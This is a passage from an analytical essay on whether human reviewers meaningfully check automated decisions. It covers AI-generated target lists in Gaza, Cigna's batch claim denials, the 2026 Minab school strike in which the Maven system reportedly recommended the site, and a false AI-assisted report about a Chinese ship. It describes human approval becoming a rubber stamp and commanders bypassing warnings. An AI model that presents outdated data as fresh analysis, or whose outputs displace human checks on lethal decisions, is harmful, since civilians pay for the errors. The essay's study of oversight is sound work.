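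At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. Checking that the target was a man could catch only the women among them. If, hypothetically, a fifth were women and reviewers caught every one, 2,960 wrongly marked men would remain on the list.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described its software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Outsiders can't check either account against the approval records.

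If the officers' account is right, the review failed mainly because the check they described could hardly reveal that the system had picked the wrong man. A more conscientious officer would have needed a different check as well as more time, since ten extra seconds with the same screen would have achieved little. Reading the intelligence behind each name might have caught many errors, but at half an hour per name it would have taken 18,500 hours.

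It is less clear that a stronger sense of responsibility would have protected anyone. One officer told the magazine that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." The officer seems to describe a moral buffer, but also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Someone who feels strongly about a strike may be thinking about the people it will avenge.

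The officers also said that the army allowed strikes on junior militants in which 15 or 20 civilians might die. A reviewer who followed that rule carefully would still have approved those strikes, so any restraint had to come from whoever set the limit.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. When the diagnosis wasn't on the list, doctors signed off on the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

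All 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full working time of about 70 doctors over the two months.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that the review came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That is a fair point, but patients can still be left with the bill. The company could also argue that its experts used their medical judgment when they wrote the list, but then the list determined the outcome and the doctor's signature added nothing.

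The doctors could refuse a denial, so the third link was probably sound. But they had not opened the files, so they could notice little about them. Making them wait ten seconds before they could click approve would only have slowed the batches. It would have been more useful for software to ask the patient's own doctor, before the claim was denied, whether the diagnosis code was wrong or incomplete. That would have taken none of the reviewer's time. Appeals were a weak substitute. According to the documents ProPublica described, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistakes would have come back to the doctors who had signed the denials.

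### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Airwars has identified 123 of them as children, all 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but several news organizations report that a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces had probably carried out the strike.

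The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school got its own entrances, a painted sports field and brightly decorated walls. The American target record still showed the building as part of the base.

An analyst recorded the change in 2019, seven years before the strike, but in a digital tool that nobody had connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating that database, according to The Decoder, which draws on a report by the Los Angeles Times. A US official told Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

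The database also displayed warnings that old records needed checking, and a senior officer had to approve every target before it went on a strike list. Three people familiar with the process told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings to save time, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a summary of CNN's report. Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war. They began with moving targets and places that threatened American forces, and left fixed sites for later.

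The procedure included friction beyond the warnings and the senior officer's consent. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that military lawyers scrutinize the target list and that reviewers normally look over targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated record would not have revealed the mistake. Every reviewer who relied on that record could repeat the error. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step that tests whether the intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is not publicly known whether anyone carried it out.

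On this evidence, two links failed. Nobody who approved the strike noticed that the building was a school. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders also had a warning that their information might be wrong but were unwilling to stop for it. Nothing suggests that a refusal would have been ineffective, since the officer who approves a target can presumably leave it off the list.

A different kind of friction would probably have helped. The people in the greatest hurry could bypass the warnings. A block on every fixed site with an expired record, lifted only after a fresh look at the site, would have been harder to ignore. Satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of children in the schoolyard. If 2,000 fixed sites had needed an hour each, fifty analysts could have finished in a 40-hour week, and the United States had some choice about when to start the war. Any site they did not reach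 could have waited, although waiting has a drawback if the site really is a naval base close to the Strait of Hormuz.

I am less confident about felt responsibility, if only because the commanders were also responsible for their own forces. The order in which analysts updated the records reflects that concern. A commander who dreaded killing civilians might have asked for new images, but could not have known from that dread which of a thousand buildings was a school. Most of the people whose job was to find out had gone. According to Harici, cuts before the war had reduced the civilian-harm staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten to one. Wes Bryant, a former official at a separate Pentagon office for protecting civilians, told Associated Press that cuts there had stopped work on updating the lists of hospitals, schools and other places that forces must not strike.

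### What the Pentagon inquiry leaves open

AI's role is uncertain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, as a program that combines data to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was built into Maven and that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. But Semafor's sources blamed human error. Semafor also noted that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, while the school site was fixed and probably came from a list compiled over decades.

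These accounts are compatible. People may have failed to correct the record, and Maven may then have recommended the site based on it. The recommendation would have looked like fresh analysis even though it contained no new information about the building.

Accounts also conflict about what the planners thought they were hitting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post the building was an approved target identified as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, but it leaves open what that person saw and how long they looked.

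The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a US official attributed the delay to failures going back years that needed further examination. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had meanwhile let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews, and that as of early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. The official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. Either way, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran may have had little chance to learn from the mistake.

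It would be hard to hold one person legally responsible on the published evidence. Just Security argues that a war crime requires intent, which a database error does not show, and that dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge for anyone who negligently failed to verify the target. A UN mission, however, found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The warnings CNN described were about the age of the records rather than this building, so they seem to be better evidence of negligence than of intent.

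### Changes to Maven

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the military had modified its AI targeting after Minab. According to Keating, Palantir's upgrades are designed to make Maven re-review the intelligence behind a target before recommending it. This adds friction to the software's process without using any of a reviewer's 86 seconds.

How much the check helps depends on what Maven compares the record with. If it rereads the same outdated database, it will identify the site as a naval base again. It needs a separate source that could reveal the error, such as a recent satellite image or the analyst's note from 2019. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services like Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. The school had been online for years, so such a comparison might well have found it.

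Somebody must still act on the result. The old database already had warnings, and commanders proceeded despite them. If a new check flagged 200 real bases for every school, commanders would soon have good reason to proceed despite its warnings too. The upgrades strengthen the first link, but they strengthen the second only if a flagged target stays off the list until someone has resolved the conflict. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

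### The Chinese ship

CNN revealed the same month that an AI-assisted report of nuclear weapons parts on a Chinese ship had been false. That case ended better because someone discovered the error before American forces boarded the ship, though one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has said publicly how the analyst used the AI or what other evidence was available. The description fits if the analyst ignored shipping documents that contradicted the AI, but if all the available evidence supported the AI's conclusion, the analyst made a reasonable mistake.

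How the error came to light is not public either. The analyst evidently missed it, but somebody later noticed and got it corrected in time. A second analyst might have checked the source, which would be evidence for second checks. Or a commander might have asked a hard question because boarding a Chinese ship was so dangerous, which would be evidence for felt responsibility. It could also have been luck. The boarding operation was at least slow enough to leave time for a correction, which a missile strike would not have been.

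### The case for speed

Sometimes a person has no time to decide. Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres a second appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away. It will hit in 30 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. If a reviewer takes 20 seconds to understand the display, requiring approval may mean leaving the ship undefended. People can instead decide beforehand where the system may fire by itself and at what kinds of object, and they can keep the power to switch it off.

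Speed can help in attack as well. A force that finds and hits a missile launcher before it moves may prevent the launch. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI let his forces finish in seconds work that had once taken hours or days. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, agrees that this gave American forces an advantage in tempo. But the need to hit moving targets quickly is no reason to hurry over a fixed site, such as a school building, that has been on a list for years.

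A more humane argument is that software does not get tired. An officer on the twelfth hour of a shift may misread coordinates or miss a building that a program would find every time. If software does the sorting, the officer can also spend more time on difficult cases, but only if the organization leaves the saved time for review. If software cuts the preparation of a target from two hours to ten minutes, a staff that prepared 50 targets a day could still prepare 50 and spend the 92 hours saved on checking them, or it could prepare 600 and check them no better than before.

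*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased in that period. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the software may not have caused the increase. Still, anyone who claims that faster targeting is also more careful should be able to show fewer civilian deaths per strike.

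Defenders of speed can also argue that the careful thinking happens earlier. Lawyers and commanders can spend weeks on a list of targets, so that approval on the day takes only a moment. According to the RUSI commentary, the timing of human judgment is increasingly central to command. Early review gives reviewers time to think, but its conclusions go out of date. Approving the Minab building as part of a naval base would have been correct in 2012 but badly wrong by 2026. Early approvals therefore need an expiry date, and reviewers can use a quick final check to look for what has changed.

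Britain is planning for faster targeting. The government's 2025 defence review called for a Digital Targeting Web to be in place by 2027. It is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, so that a drone or an aircraft could strike a threat that a ship had detected. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that slides about the project contain the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The Ministry of Defence's published policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and the government has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

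The slides and the policy may be compatible. "Involvement" could mean approving each strike, but it could also mean supervising the system or setting its limits in advance. The slogan might also refer mainly to moving data between sensors and headquarters, which is much less controversial to automate than firing a weapon.

If it does apply to strikes, much depends on which cases count as exceptions. Having a person review 50 of 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 25 hours, which two or three people could manage in a day. But a system that refers only low-confidence cases would miss a high-confidence error, such as a school that every connected database lists as a naval base. A rule that referred every fixed site with an old record would have sent the school in Minab to a person, as apparently happened in February 2026. That person would still have needed both a recent photograph and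 permission to delay the strike.
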